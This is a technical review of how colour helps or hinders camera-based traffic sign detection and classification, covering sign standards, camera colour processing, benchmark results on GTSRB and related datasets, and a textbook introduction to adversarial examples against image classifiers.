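# The role of colour in camera-based traffic sign recognition and its adversarial robustness

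## What does colour add to a traffic sign, and what does a camera record of it?

In traffic sign recognition, a computer finds the road signs in a camera image and identifies the type of each. Many cars use it to show the driver the current speed limit, and automated vehicles need it to obey the rules of the road. In *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey of ways to fool such systems, Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out that the task depends on camera images alone, so a laser scanner cannot make up for a misread sign.

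Traffic signs convey their meaning through colour, outline, a central symbol and sometimes a word. A driver who misses one of these cues can usually rely on the others. It is less clear whether a computer can, because a modern recogniser learns from thousands of example images and its designers do not choose which cues it uses. Colour is easy to rely on but unreliable, because it shifts with the weather, the street lighting and the age of the paint, and someone who wants a car to misread a sign can change its colour with a sticker or a lamp. A system that ignored colour would avoid some of these problems, but it would lose any part of the message that only colour conveys.

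### How sign systems code their messages

Most of Europe and many other countries base their signs on the 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*. Under Article 8, each class of sign has characteristic shapes and colours, and states should use symbols rather than words where possible. A danger warning is an upright triangle with a red border or, in some states, a yellow square standing on one corner. "Give way" is a downward-pointing triangle with a red border and no symbol. "Stop" is normally a red octagon. Prohibitions are circles with a wide red border, and mandatory signs are usually blue circles with a white symbol. Signs that inform or direct are mostly rectangles.

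Shape alone distinguishes most of these classes. The treaty even allows warning triangles and prohibition circles to have either a white or a yellow background, with no change in meaning.

The United States has its own standard, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), published by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). FHWA's *Part 1 General* (2023) counts driving automation systems among the vehicle operators whom a sign may address, and it assigns meanings to 11 of the 13 colours in its official code. Red means stop or prohibition, yellow means warning, and orange means temporary traffic control, mostly roadworks. Fluorescent pink is for managing incidents such as crashes, and fluorescent yellow-green is for warnings about pedestrians, cyclists, playgrounds and schools. Green is for permitted movements and directions, blue for services, tourist information and evacuation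 routes, brown for recreational and cultural sites, and purple for lanes restricted to vehicles with an electronic toll account. Black and white both mean regulation, and FHWA holds coral and light blue in reserve. According to the news feed of FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways*, a first revision of the current edition followed on 5 March 2026. The changes listed in FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* do not affect the colour code.

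American sign shapes convey much of the same information as this colour code. FHWA's *Part 2 Signs* (2023) reserves the octagon for the stop sign, the downward triangle for "yield", the circle for the advance warning of a railway crossing and a sideways pennant for no-passing zones. A stop sign would therefore still be identifiable in grey. The diamond is shared by the whole family of warnings, and the rectangle by regulatory signs, guide signs and some warnings, so colour matters more for telling these signs apart. Even then, colour is rarely the only cue, since a brown rectangle pointing to a state park also has the park's name on it.

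Federal regulations set tolerance limits for each traffic sign colour. State agencies may choose the wording of a new sign, but they may not use a colour that has no assigned meaning. One colour also may not fade into another across the face of an ordinary traffic sign.

### Where colour carries a meaning of its own

The clearest American example is the difference between permanent and temporary warnings. The Texas manual, from TxDOT, the state's transport department, makes warning signs diamonds with black lettering and border on yellow unless a specific provision differs. One such provision covers roadworks. FHWA's *2009 Edition Chapter 6F. Temporary Traffic Control Zone Devices* (2009) required black on orange for warning signs in work zones, and the current colour code keeps orange for that purpose. A diamond with a bent black arrow therefore warns of a bend in the road if it is yellow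 and a bend created by the roadworks if it is orange. The 2009 rules had exceptions, though. The warning of a railway crossing stayed yellow inside a work zone, so a yellow sign did not prove that the road was in its normal state.

Confusing the two does limited harm to a driver, who should slow down for either. The confusion could matter more for an automated vehicle that compares the road with a stored map, because orange indicates that the map may be out of date.

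The best-known pairs in the Vienna system are circular signs. A number in a red-bordered circle is a maximum speed limit, and a number on a blue disc is a compulsory minimum speed. A bicycle in a red-bordered circle bans cycles, while a bicycle on a blue disc marks a track that cyclists must use. If a state leaves out the optional red bar across the banned bicycle, the two signs have the same outline and symbol but nearly opposite meanings. The table lists these and other pairs, with the cues that would remain without colour.

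| Signs | What they share | What colour separates | What remains without colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent and temporary warnings (United States) | Diamond, black symbol | Yellow or orange ground | Overall brightness |
| Maximum and minimum speed (Vienna system) | Circle, number | White or yellow with red border, or blue | Dark figure on light, or light on dark |
| Cycles banned and cycle track (Vienna system) | Circle, bicycle | White or yellow with red border, or blue | The same reversal, and the bar if there is one |
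| Ordinary and temporary direction signs (Vienna system) | Rectangle or arrow, place names | Orange or yellow ground for temporary signs | Light or dark lettering, in some countries |
| Mountain road closed and open (Vienna system) | White word on a panel | Red or green panel | The word itself |

Most rows still have an entry in the last column. For the speed and bicycle signs, it is contrast polarity, meaning which parts of the sign are lighter and which darker. A black number on white and a white number on blue remain easy to tell apart in a black-and-white photograph. Only the American yellow and orange diamonds differ in brightness alone in such a photograph, at least when both bear the same symbol.

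Contrast polarity can also be ambiguous, however, because Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* lets electronic variable message signs swap light and dark where legibility requires it. An illuminated speed limit may therefore show pale digits on a black ground, the same polarity as a minimum speed sign. The same article forbids any change to the red of the border or of a red symbol, so the red ring is the cue that printed and electronic versions share. A recogniser without colour would have to identify the ring by its outline and brightness.

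### From painted surface to pixel

A camera does not record the colour of the paint. It records light, and the amount that it registers depends on the lighting, the surface and the sensor together. For each of its three colour channels the recorded value is

$$c_k=\int E(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,Q_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda,\qquad k\in\{R,G,B\},$$

where $E$ is the light that falls on the sign at each wavelength $\lambda$, $S$ is the share of it that the surface reflects towards the camera, and $Q_k$ is the sensitivity of the sensor in that channel. In words, recorded light equals illumination times surface reflectance times sensor sensitivity, added up over the spectrum. At night much of $E$ comes from the car's own headlamps, which retroreflective sheeting sends back towards the vehicle.

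Because $E$ and $S$ affect a pixel only through their product, no one can tell from a single pixel whether the surface or the light was orange. For example, a yellow sign background might give red, green and blue values of (255, 200, 0) in white light. Under a lamp with 35 per cent less green, the green value falls to 130 and the camera records (255, 130, 0), which is what an orange sign would give in white light. This arithmetic treats pixel values as proportional to light. Real cameras compress the values before storage, but the ambiguity remains.

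The sensor cannot distinguish colours on its own, because each of its cells measures light of every visible wavelength. Manufacturers therefore cover it with a colour filter array, which admits one colour to each cell. In the usual design, the Bayer pattern, every block of two by two cells has two green filters, one red and one blue, though some car cameras use other filters. The raw picture holds one number per pixel. Software then estimates the two missing values from the neighbouring cells, a step called demosaicking, so two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are estimates.

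The estimates are good on a large, evenly painted sign but may not be on a distant one. A sign that covers 15 by 15 pixels has about 56 cells behind red filters, and its red border may be a pixel or two wide, with white on one side and trees on the other. Demosaicking then blends the border with its surroundings or produces coloured fringes that are not on the sign.

The next step is white balance, in which the camera or its software estimates the colour of the light and multiplies each channel by a gain so that grey surfaces come out grey. If a warm lamp makes a grey card register as (150, 120, 75), gains of 0.8, 1 and 1.6 bring it back to (120, 120, 120). A correct estimate would likewise turn the false orange of the earlier example back into yellow. But there is no grey card on the road, so the camera has to infer the light from the scene, and a wrong estimate shifts every colour in the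 picture.

### What a greyscale image loses

The finished image is in RGB format, which stores each pixel as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. This format suits screens but mixes colour with brightness, since a shadow lowers all three numbers. Two other formats separate colour from brightness.

HSV describes a pixel by hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour circle, in degrees, with red at 0, green at 120 and blue at 240. Saturation is the distance from grey, computed as the gap between the largest and smallest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers, divided by the largest. Value is the largest number, here as a fraction of 255. If a shadow halves all three numbers, the value halves but hue and saturation do not change, which makes HSV appealing for finding red signs in changing light.

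YUV, which comes from television, has one brightness channel and two colour channels. The brightness channel is the luminance,

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B,$$

with weights that reflect the eye's greater sensitivity to green. The colour channels measure how far blue and red depart from it: $U=0.492(B-Y)$ and $V=0.877(R-Y)$. (This $V$ has nothing to do with the value in HSV.) A greyscale image keeps $Y$ and discards the rest.

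How much that costs depends on which colours sit next to each other, as four plausible sign colours show.

| Colour | R, G, B | Hue | Saturation | Value | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200, 30, 40 | 356° | 0.85 | 0.78 | 82 |
| Blue | 0, 90, 180 | 210° | 1.00 | 0.71 | 73 |
| Yellow | 255, 200, 0 | 47° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 194 |
| Orange | 255, 130, 0 | 31° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 153 |

Red and blue lie almost on opposite sides of the colour circle, yet their luminances differ by only 9 levels out of 255, so they nearly merge in greyscale. This hardly matters for a speed limit sign, where the number is black on white and the ring is dark against a light background, but it does matter for signs that put red directly on blue. The no-parking sign of the Vienna system has a blue background, a wide red border and a red diagonal, and in greyscale it looks almost like a plain dark disc. The blue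 sign that gives a driver priority on a narrow road has a white arrow for the driver's own direction and a red one for oncoming traffic, and the red arrow would be similarly hard to see. Article 7 of the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* permits states to add a narrow light strip between two dark colours, or a dark strip between two light ones, which keeps the outline visible with or without colour.

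Yellow and orange are further apart, at 41 levels, but only under equal lighting. A passing cloud can easily dim the yellow sign by about a fifth, which lowers its luminance from 194 to 153, the same as the orange sign's, while its hue stays at 47 degrees. A greyscale recogniser could try to compare the brightness of the sign's background with something else on the sign, but everything else is black in both versions, and black is a poor reference for brightness. It would have to rely on the surroundings, such as traffic cones.

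Greyscale preserves the differences between light and dark but reduces those between colours of similar brightness. Sign designers want their signs to be legible at night and at a distance, so they have mostly used light against dark for the important contrasts, which greyscale therefore preserves.

### How recognisers learn from images

A recognition system usually has two parts. The detector searches the full road image and draws a box around each sign. The classifier names the type of sign in the box, for example "speed limit 50". Colour could help the two in different ways, because the detector has to find a small red ring among the other objects in a street, while the classifier starts with a sign and has to identify its type.

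The standard tool for both parts over the past decade has been the convolutional network, a neural network that applies small learned filters across an image. Each filter in the first layer is a grid of weights, often three by three or five by five pixels, with a separate grid for each colour channel. If the weights are alike in all three channels, the filter responds to edges between light and dark. If they are positive for red and negative for green, it responds to a change from red to green even where brightness is constant. Later layers combine these responses into corners, rings and digits. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce errors on labelled examples, so a network will use hue to the extent that hue helped on those examples. Greyscale input has only one channel, so a network trained on it cannot learn filters that compare colours.

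The choice of examples therefore matters. The most common source is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues used for a public competition and then described in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They recorded about ten hours of daytime video while driving on various types of German road in March, October and November 2010, at 25 frames per second and with automatic exposure. They stored the video in raw Bayer form and later converted the sign images to RGB with a demosaicking method that follows edges and assumes that hue is locally constant.

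A car's camera records more images of a sign when the car passes it slowly, which would leave stop signs and low speed limits overrepresented. To prevent this, the team kept exactly 30 evenly spaced images of each physical sign and dropped signs with fewer. They also dropped sign types with fewer than nine examples. This reduced the data from 144,769 labelled images in 70 classes to 51,840 images in 43 classes, showing somewhat more than 1,700 physical signs. The images range from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels. The team put all images of a physical sign in the same part of the data so that no classifier could score well on the test by remembering a particular sign.

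Stallkamp and colleagues also supplied ready-made measurements for entrants without a background in image processing, which measured shape and colour separately. One set described the directions of edges, another described patterns of light and dark in greyscale versions of the images, and a third was a 256-bin histogram of the hues in each image. In the competition, convolutional networks classified the signs more accurately than the human test subjects did.

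GTSRB provides limited evidence about colour. Its images were all taken in daylight, so none show signs lit by sodium lamps or headlights. They also come from a single country, and the 43 classes do not include the blue minimum speed sign, the blue cycle track sign or the American diamond signs. A classifier that does well on GTSRB without colour has therefore not been tested on the pairs of signs for which colour matters most.

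The usual American counterpart to GTSRB is LISA, also from 2011. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it has 47 classes and about 6,000 annotated images, with frames from 640 by 480 to 1024 by 522 pixels. Because LISA includes whole road scenes, it can be used to test detectors as well as classifiers. It is much smaller than GTSRB, but most of the attack studies in their survey were based on these two datasets.

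### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it while people still read it correctly. In the textbook version the attacker starts from an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the model $f$ as wrong as possible, while no pixel value moves by more than a small bound $\varepsilon$:

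$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps, bringing the values back into the permitted range after each one. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, say "speed limit 80" in place of "stop", lowers the loss for that answer instead.

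Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning they need access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the output, but this is often enough. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an early black-box attack on a GTSRB classifier, in which the attackers trained a substitute model on the target's outputs, used the substitute to work out how to alter the images, and found that the target misclassified them too. Researchers report either the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies in the way the attacker intended, or robust accuracy, which is the share it still classifies correctly.

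The bound on pixel values suits digital experiments better than physical signs. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 8 levels out of 255. Changing the yellow of the earlier example to the orange takes 70 levels in the green channel, far outside that bound, although a driver would still read the same black arrow on the same diamond. Attacks on real signs need other limits, such as the size of a sticker or the colours a printer can produce, and they have to work from many distances and in different weather. One common technique, expectation over transformation, therefore optimises the altered sign over many random versions of the picture that vary in rotation, scale, brightness, saturation and hue.

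## Is colour needed to find a sign in a road scene?

Colour is not strictly necessary for finding a sign in a road scene, but it can help. A sign 16 pixels across covers about 250 of the million or so pixels in a typical road image, and from 1990 onwards many systems began by using colour to narrow the search. By 2013, detectors that learned patterns of grey values or edge directions mostly found German signs more reliably than a hand-built method based on colour and shape. However, detectors with access to both colour and shape have done better than those with only one, and some perform much worse on video without colour.

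### The colour-first pipeline

Gómez-Moreno, Maldonado-Bascón and colleagues (2010), in *Goal Evaluation of Segmentation Algorithms for Traffic Sign Recognition*, describe a system of this kind, which they built to make an inventory of road signs in Spain. It starts by sorting pixels by colour. In the version that worked best, the software divides each pixel's red, green and blue values by their sum, which gives three shares, $r$, $g$ and $b$. Like hue, these shares do not change in shadow, and other systems convert the image to HSV and use hue instead. A pixel counts as red if

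$$r=\frac{R}{R+G+B}\ge T_R\quad\text{and}\quad g=\frac{G}{R+G+B}\le T_G,$$

where the team found the thresholds $T_R$ and $T_G$ by trial. Blue pixels need a high $b$ and yellow pixels a high $r+g$. White has no hue, so a white pixel must have three nearly equal shares and be bright.

This produces one black-and-white mask per colour. The software groups touching pixels in each mask into blobs, so that a red ring becomes a single object. To identify a blob's shape, it measures the distance from the centre to the edge in 64 directions. A circle gives 64 similar distances, while a triangle gives three peaks. A Fourier transform converts the distances into frequency strengths that stay the same if the sign is tilted, and the software compares these with stored values for a triangle, circle, rectangle and semicircle. It treats the octagon of a stop sign as a circle, and the next stage distinguishes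 the two.

That stage shrinks the blob to a greyscale image of 31 by 31 pixels and passes it to a classifier. Colour still matters here because the classifier compares each blob only with signs of the same colour and shape, at most 114 of the system's 552. This saves time, but a blob with the wrong colour label can't be identified correctly.

### Why fixed colour rules fail

Suppose $T_R$ is 0.5, $T_G$ is 0.32, and low evening sun contains 20 per cent less green and 50 per cent less blue than daylight. If the camera's white balance does not correct for this, the rule gives the following results for three plausible surfaces.

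| Surface | Daylight R, G, B | Shares r, g | Red? | Evening R, G, B | Shares r, g | Red? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh red border | 200, 30, 40 | 0.74, 0.11 | Yes | 200, 24, 20 | 0.82, 0.10 | Yes |
| Faded red border | 200, 120, 120 | 0.45, 0.27 | No | 200, 96, 60 | 0.56, 0.27 | Yes |
| Tan wall | 150, 110, 90 | 0.43, 0.31 | No | 150, 88, 45 | 0.53, 0.31 | Yes |

The fresh red pixel passes easily both times. Its hue moves from 356 degrees to 1 degree, crossing the zero point of the colour circle, so a hue rule for red has to accept both ends of the scale. The evening light causes a false alarm because the wall also counts as red.

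Fading causes the opposite error, because years of sunlight bleach red paint towards pink and the faded border no longer passes the threshold in daylight. Lowering $T_R$ to 0.45 would recover it, but would leave the wall only 0.02 short of passing. Fading also weakens the border in greyscale, though less severely. The red's luminance rises from 82 to 144, so its contrast with a white background of 240 falls from 158 levels to 96, which still leaves a clear edge.

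White is harder still. Gómez-Moreno and colleagues got their highest recognition rate when a white pixel's red share could differ from its green and blue shares by at most 0.13. In the same evening light, a white surface of (240, 240, 240) becomes (240, 192, 120), so its red and blue shares differ by 0.22 and it no longer counts as white. Raising the limit to 0.17 gave slightly fewer recognitions, but also no false ones and one fewer lost sign.

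Sensor noise also makes dark pixels unreliable. A nearly black pixel of (6, 4, 4) is not red under the rule, but noise of one or two levels can turn it into (8, 4, 3), which is red. The Spanish system therefore treated all coloured pixels below a certain brightness as black.

Even a perfect colour rule would also pick out brake lights, shop fronts and blue cars. If a red object stands behind a red-bordered sign, the two can merge into one blob with no recognisable outline. Rules for red and blue do not transfer well to the United States, where warnings are yellow diamonds and many other signs are white rectangles.

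### Finding signs without colour

The simplest alternative to colour is to look for edges in a greyscale image and treat every closed outline as a candidate. Gómez-Moreno and colleagues compared the two by changing only the first stage of their system. They used 313 images chosen from a much larger collection for their difficulty, which came from rain, poor light, partly hidden signs or backgrounds of a similar colour. Normalised colour shares did best, with 69.5 per cent of all possible recognitions, and reached 78.3 per cent on a second set taken with different cameras in different places. Hue and saturation did no better and took longer to compute. Edge methods did worse overall and produced far too many false candidates, although they worked best for the white sign that ends a prohibition. The team concluded that edges could supplement colour but not replace it.

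Other colour-free methods are more selective than those edge methods, which had no model of a sign. One is radial symmetry, which Loy and Zelinsky used to find octagonal, square and triangular signs. Each edge pixel votes for points at a set distance along the line perpendicular to the edge, and the votes pile up at the centre of a regular shape.

Greenhalgh and Mirmehdi (2012), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Using MSER and Random Forests*, looked instead for regions that keep their shape as the brightness threshold changes. Their software turns a greyscale image into black and white at many thresholds and keeps the regions whose shape hardly changes from one to the next, so it doesn't depend on a single correct threshold. The white interior of a sign usually keeps its shape because a dark border surrounds it. For signs with red or blue backgrounds, the software does the same with an image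 in which each pixel's value is the larger of its red and blue shares. On a scale of 0 to 255, a grey pixel has a value of 85 in that image. Their worked example uses thresholds from 86 to 102, so even a weakly coloured region can be a candidate, and whether it is kept then depends on its shape.

They compared this system with an earlier one from the Spanish group that used fixed hue and saturation thresholds. On three videos with 57 signs in total, the new system correctly recognised 88 per cent of the signs and the older one 33 per cent. Part of that gap comes from the systems' different classifiers. The new system picked out 54 of the signs as candidates, and the older one picked out 36. In thick fog, the new system picked out all five signs and the older one picked out one. The sample is small, and the new system still used colour for some signs, so the result is stronger evidence for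 flexible thresholds than for greyscale. In *Traffic Signs Classification using Convolutional Neural Network (CNN)*, Verma, Khan and Tiwari (2021) report that another version of the system was 89.2 per cent accurate on white signs, which it found in greyscale, and 92.1 per cent accurate on coloured ones.

Greyscale is still used outdoors. *Data collection from highways* (2026), which describes a roadside vehicle counter, gives two reasons for discarding colour. Doing so cuts memory traffic to a third, and colour changes with the time of day far more than the luminance contrast between vehicles and road does.

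### What learned detectors changed

In *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images*, Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues (2013) compared detectors that learn from example images with detectors that follow hand-written rules. Their German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark has 900 full road images, taken by day and at dusk, containing 1,206 signs. They set aside 300 of the images for testing.

Houben and colleagues ran three baseline detectors of their own. The first, the Viola-Jones detector, compared the summed grey values of neighbouring rectangles. The second used gradient histograms, which divide a window into small cells and count the edge directions in each. The third was a recent method designed for traffic signs, which estimated how likely each pixel was to have a sign colour and then searched the result for circles and triangles. The team expected this specialised method to perform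 best.

Eighteen outside teams then took part in the benchmark. The table gives the scores of the baselines and the three leading teams. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 per cent only if a detector finds every sign without a false alarm.

| Detector | Main cues | Prohibitory | Danger | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team wgy@HIT501 | Edge directions | 100 | 99.91 | 100 |
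| Team VISICS | Colour and edges together | 100 | 100 | 96.98 |
| Team LITS1 | Colour filter, then shape, edges and colour | 100 | 98.85 | 92 |
| Viola-Jones | Grey values | 90.81 | 46.26 | 44.87 |
| Gradient histograms | Edge directions | 70.33 | 35.94 | 12.01 |
| Specialised method | Colour, then shape | 26.09 | 30.41 | 12.86 |

The specialised method came last on prohibitory and danger signs and narrowly avoided last place on mandatory ones. Among the leading teams, the one that started by filtering for colour had the most trouble with the blue mandatory signs. Houben and colleagues suspected that shades of blue are hard to tell apart in natural scenes, and that vandals can reach these signs more easily because they stand near the ground. The winning team found all the mandatory signs from edge directions, but needed several seconds per image. The scores show that a detector can work without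 colour, but not how much colour helps, because the detectors also differ in many other ways.

In *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*, Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015) tested colour and shape separately. They used two related detectors that split each image into ten channels, three for colour and seven for the strength and direction of edges, and ran each with the colour channels alone, the edge channels alone, and all ten. Shape was the stronger cue for both stop signs and speed limit signs. One detector did almost as well with the edge channels alone as with all ten, while the other relied more on colour, but using all ten worked best in every case. The comparison does not isolate hue, because one of the three colour channels holds lightness, which a greyscale image would also keep.

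American speed limit signs, whose colour and shape are both weak cues, are harder to detect than stop signs or yellow warning signs. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2014), in *Traffic sign detection for U.S. roads*, found 93.6 per cent of stop signs and 89.2 per cent of yellow warning signs, with about one false alarm in every eleven images for each group. For the white rectangular speed limit signs, the detector found only 47.7 per cent and raised 1.64 false alarms per image. Their 2015 detectors did much better on these signs but still scored below 90 per cent on the area measure, while the better detector scored 96 per cent or more on the other groups. The missing colour does not fully explain the difference, since plain rectangles are also common in streets.

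A detector trained on colour images can come to depend on colour. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) tested several benchmark algorithms on degraded road video. Removing the colour cut average detection performance by about 63 per cent, more than darkening or blur did and far more than shadow, which cut it by 16 per cent. The study attributes this to the importance of colour for certain algorithms, so the drop probably varied widely between them. The effect also varied among classifiers in *CURE-TSR* (2017), where severe loss of colour reduced the accuracy of colour-based classifiers by at least 10 per cent but did not affect intensity-based ones. A detector trained on greyscale images from the start might have learned to use other cues, so a large drop does not prove that the task requires colour.

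Current detectors are mostly neural networks without a separate colour stage. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists several that output bounding boxes and sign types from a single camera image. These networks have no colour threshold to inspect, so only a test can show how much they use hue. The channel test and the decolourised video date from 2015 and 2019, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy a current detector would lose without colour. Training the same network on the same scenes, once in colour and once in greyscale, would measure that loss.

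Some newer systems add a cue that does not depend on daylight. The detector in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines the camera image with distance and reflection strength measured by a laser scanner. Signs are designed to reflect strongly, so they stand out from their surroundings, and the distance shows whether a candidate is in a plausible place beside the road. The laser data helps most with distant signs that cover few pixels.

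### Colour as a way to save computing

Colour rules are still used mainly because they need little computation. Shustanov and Yakimov (2017), in *A Method for Traffic Sign Recognition with CNN using GPU*, first extract the red and blue pixels in HSV and remove isolated specks, which takes 7 to 10 milliseconds for a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels on a small graphics processor. They then search the remaining pixels for signs by shape. With simple template matching as the last step, this filtering raised accuracy from 89.3 to 97.3 per cent and speed from 25 to 43 frames per second. When a convolutional network replaced the templates, the system reached 99.94 per cent accuracy at 50 frames per second. The accuracy test covered only prohibitory and danger signs with red borders, and the system was designed for daylight and good visibility, the easiest conditions for a colour rule.

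*Hybrid Approach to Traffic Sign Recognition Based on Color Segmentation* follows the same plan with a small convolutional network. Its first stage combines colour with outlines, grey-value patterns and gradient histograms, and passes on only the promising regions, which reduces the image data to between a tenth and a twentieth of its original size. Colour accounts for only part of that reduction. In any such design, a faded sign that fails the colour test and is not picked out by another cue never reaches the network, so even a very good classifier cannot recognise it.

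## How much does a classifier lose when colour is removed?

A classifier loses very little accuracy without colour if it was also trained without it. On GTSRB, the German benchmark of 43 sign types, the loss is less than half a percentage point, and one early greyscale network set a record. A classifier trained on colour images and then given grey ones does much worse, with losses of 10 per cent or more in some tests. This larger loss shows how much a particular network has come to rely on colour, even though the 43 signs can be recognised almost as well without it.

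### The greyscale record of 2011

In *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, Sermanet and LeCun (2011) scored 98.97 per cent in the first phase of the GTSRB competition with 32 by 32 pixel colour images. This was 0.01 points behind the best entry and slightly above the human score of 98.81 per cent. After the phase ended, they set a new record of 99.17 per cent with greyscale images.

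They used colour images in YUV format and normalised the contrast of the luminance channel, which brings out edges in dark or washed-out pictures, but left the two colour channels raw. If a shadow halves every pixel value, normalisation largely restores the pattern of light and dark, but the colour signal stays halved. For the fresh red border in the earlier examples, $V$ drops from 104 to 52. Only the colour network received this variation in its input, so the comparison may understate what well-prepared colour can add.

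The record does not isolate the effect of colour, because the network that set it also had a larger classifier stage. Sermanet and LeCun made a cleaner comparison by leaving the filters at random values and training only the classifier stage, which let them compare many designs quickly. Versions without colour often did better there too. But random filters put colour at a disadvantage, because a filter that subtracts green from red can arise only by chance, whereas training would produce one if it reduced errors.

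Sermanet and LeCun also looked at the images that their record-setting network got most badly wrong, and said that colour would have helped with these.

In the final stage of the competition, which used new test images, a greyscale network from the same team scored 98.31 per cent, while the winner, a committee of colour networks, scored 99.46 per cent. That gap doesn't isolate colour either, because the committee, according to Stallkamp and colleagues, worked with images of 48 by 48 pixels and trained on five differently adjusted versions of each one.

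### The same network with and without colour

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained a small version of VGG, a widely used type of convolutional network, once on the colour images of GTSRB and once on greyscale copies. This version had six convolutional layers and took images of 32 by 32 pixels. They tested both trained networks on ordinary images and on negatives, in which light and dark are swapped. Ten people did the same task, choosing from a chart of sign types, and did not know that the images included negatives.

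| Per cent correct | Colour | Greyscale | Colour negative | Greyscale negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 98.54 | 98.12 | 12.66 | 12.29 |
| People | 98.48 | 98.00 | 97.31 | 96.41 |

Without colour, the network lost 0.42 points on ordinary images and the people lost 0.48, so colour was nearly redundant for both, at least on these 43 signs.

### Is 0.42 points a real difference?

The GTSRB test set has 12,630 images, so 0.42 points is about 53 images. If each image were an independent trial, the standard error of the difference between the two networks would be

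$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{e_1(1-e_1)+e_2(1-e_2)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0146\times 0.9854+0.0188\times 0.9812}{12{,}630}}\approx 0.0016,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two error rates and $n$ is the number of images. That is 0.16 points, and the usual 95 per cent margin is about twice as large, 0.32 points. On this calculation the colour network is better by more than chance would explain.

The images are not independent, though. GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, so its test set shows only 421 signs. A network that misreads a dirty sign in one image will probably misread it in the next. The standard correction multiplies the margin by the square root of the design effect,

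$$D=1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of images per sign, here 30, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on two images of the same sign. It is 0 if the errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 if all 30 images succeed or fail together.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent number of independent images | 95 per cent margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,630 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 3,238 | 0.62 |
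| 0.5 | 815 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 421 | 1.73 |

A correlation of only 0.03 would raise the margin above 0.42 points. Hosseini and colleagues do not report the correlation for their networks, but the competition winner's errors give a rough idea of its size. The winner misread 68 test images, and Stallkamp and colleagues traced more than 15 per cent of its errors to a single physical sign. The errors on that sign alone imply a correlation of at least 0.05.

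This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because both networks were tested on the same images and tend to misread the same hard signs. A paired comparison would allow for that, but it needs the number of images that only one of the two networks misread, which Hosseini and colleagues do not report. They also give only one score for each network, so the effect of retraining from a different random start is unknown. The safest reading is that colour added between zero and about one point.

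The same caution applies to the competition's claim that a machine beat the best human reader. The committee led by 0.24 percentage points, or about 30 images. Stallkamp and colleagues found this lead significant with McNemar's test ($p=0.014$), but that test also assumes that images are independent.

### Why negatives defeat the networks

Hosseini and colleagues made negatives by subtracting each channel value from its maximum. A red border of (200, 30, 40) becomes (55, 225, 215), a pale cyan on the opposite side of the colour circle, and its luminance rises from 82 to 173. A white background of 240 becomes a nearly black 15, while the edges stay in the same place.

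A network that used only the positions of edges would therefore lose nothing on negatives, but both networks lost almost 86 points. The greyscale images had no hue to reverse, so swapping light and dark must have been enough by itself to cause that network's collapse. The colour network also faced reversed hues, yet it lost practically the same amount. Hue may still have contributed to its loss, because random guessing scores 3.76 per cent and the score had little room to fall further.

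This can happen because many networks, including VGG, replace negative filter responses with zero before passing them on. For example, a filter that subtracts the left pixel from the right one gives +225 at an edge from 15 to 240, but −225 at the same edge in the negative image. Later layers then receive no signal from this filter at an edge where it used to respond strongly. Another filter may respond to the reversed edge, but training has never linked that response to the correct traffic sign.

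Hosseini and colleagues blame the drop on the uniformity of the training images. In GTSRB, each sign type always has the same light and dark parts. They trained the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and its accuracy fell only from 83.17 to 46.16 per cent. Birds and cars come in many colours, so that network had learned to recognise a class in several combinations of light and dark.

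A greyscale recogniser needs polarity to tell maximum from minimum speed signs, so relying on it isn't necessarily a fault for traffic signs. That reliance is more likely to cause trouble with electronic signs that swap light and dark, which the experiment did not cover. In the experiment, training on more negatives raised accuracy on them, but retraining on negatives alone made the network worse at ordinary images.

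### When colour disappears after training

A network that has learned to use colour can lose it when a sign fades or a camera fails. *CURE-TSR* simulated colour loss at five levels for 14 sign types. The classifiers trained on 7,292 unaltered images and were tested on 3,334 images at each level. Severe colour loss harmed both the colour-based classifiers and those that used gradient histograms, whose performance fell by at least 10 per cent even though they do not record hue. This may be because colour loss can weaken an edge between two colours of similar brightness.

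Other faults did more damage. Severe blur or overexposure reduced every method's performance by at least 27 per cent, and severe video compression errors reduced it by at least 46 per cent. These faults destroy or displace the signs' outlines and symbols.

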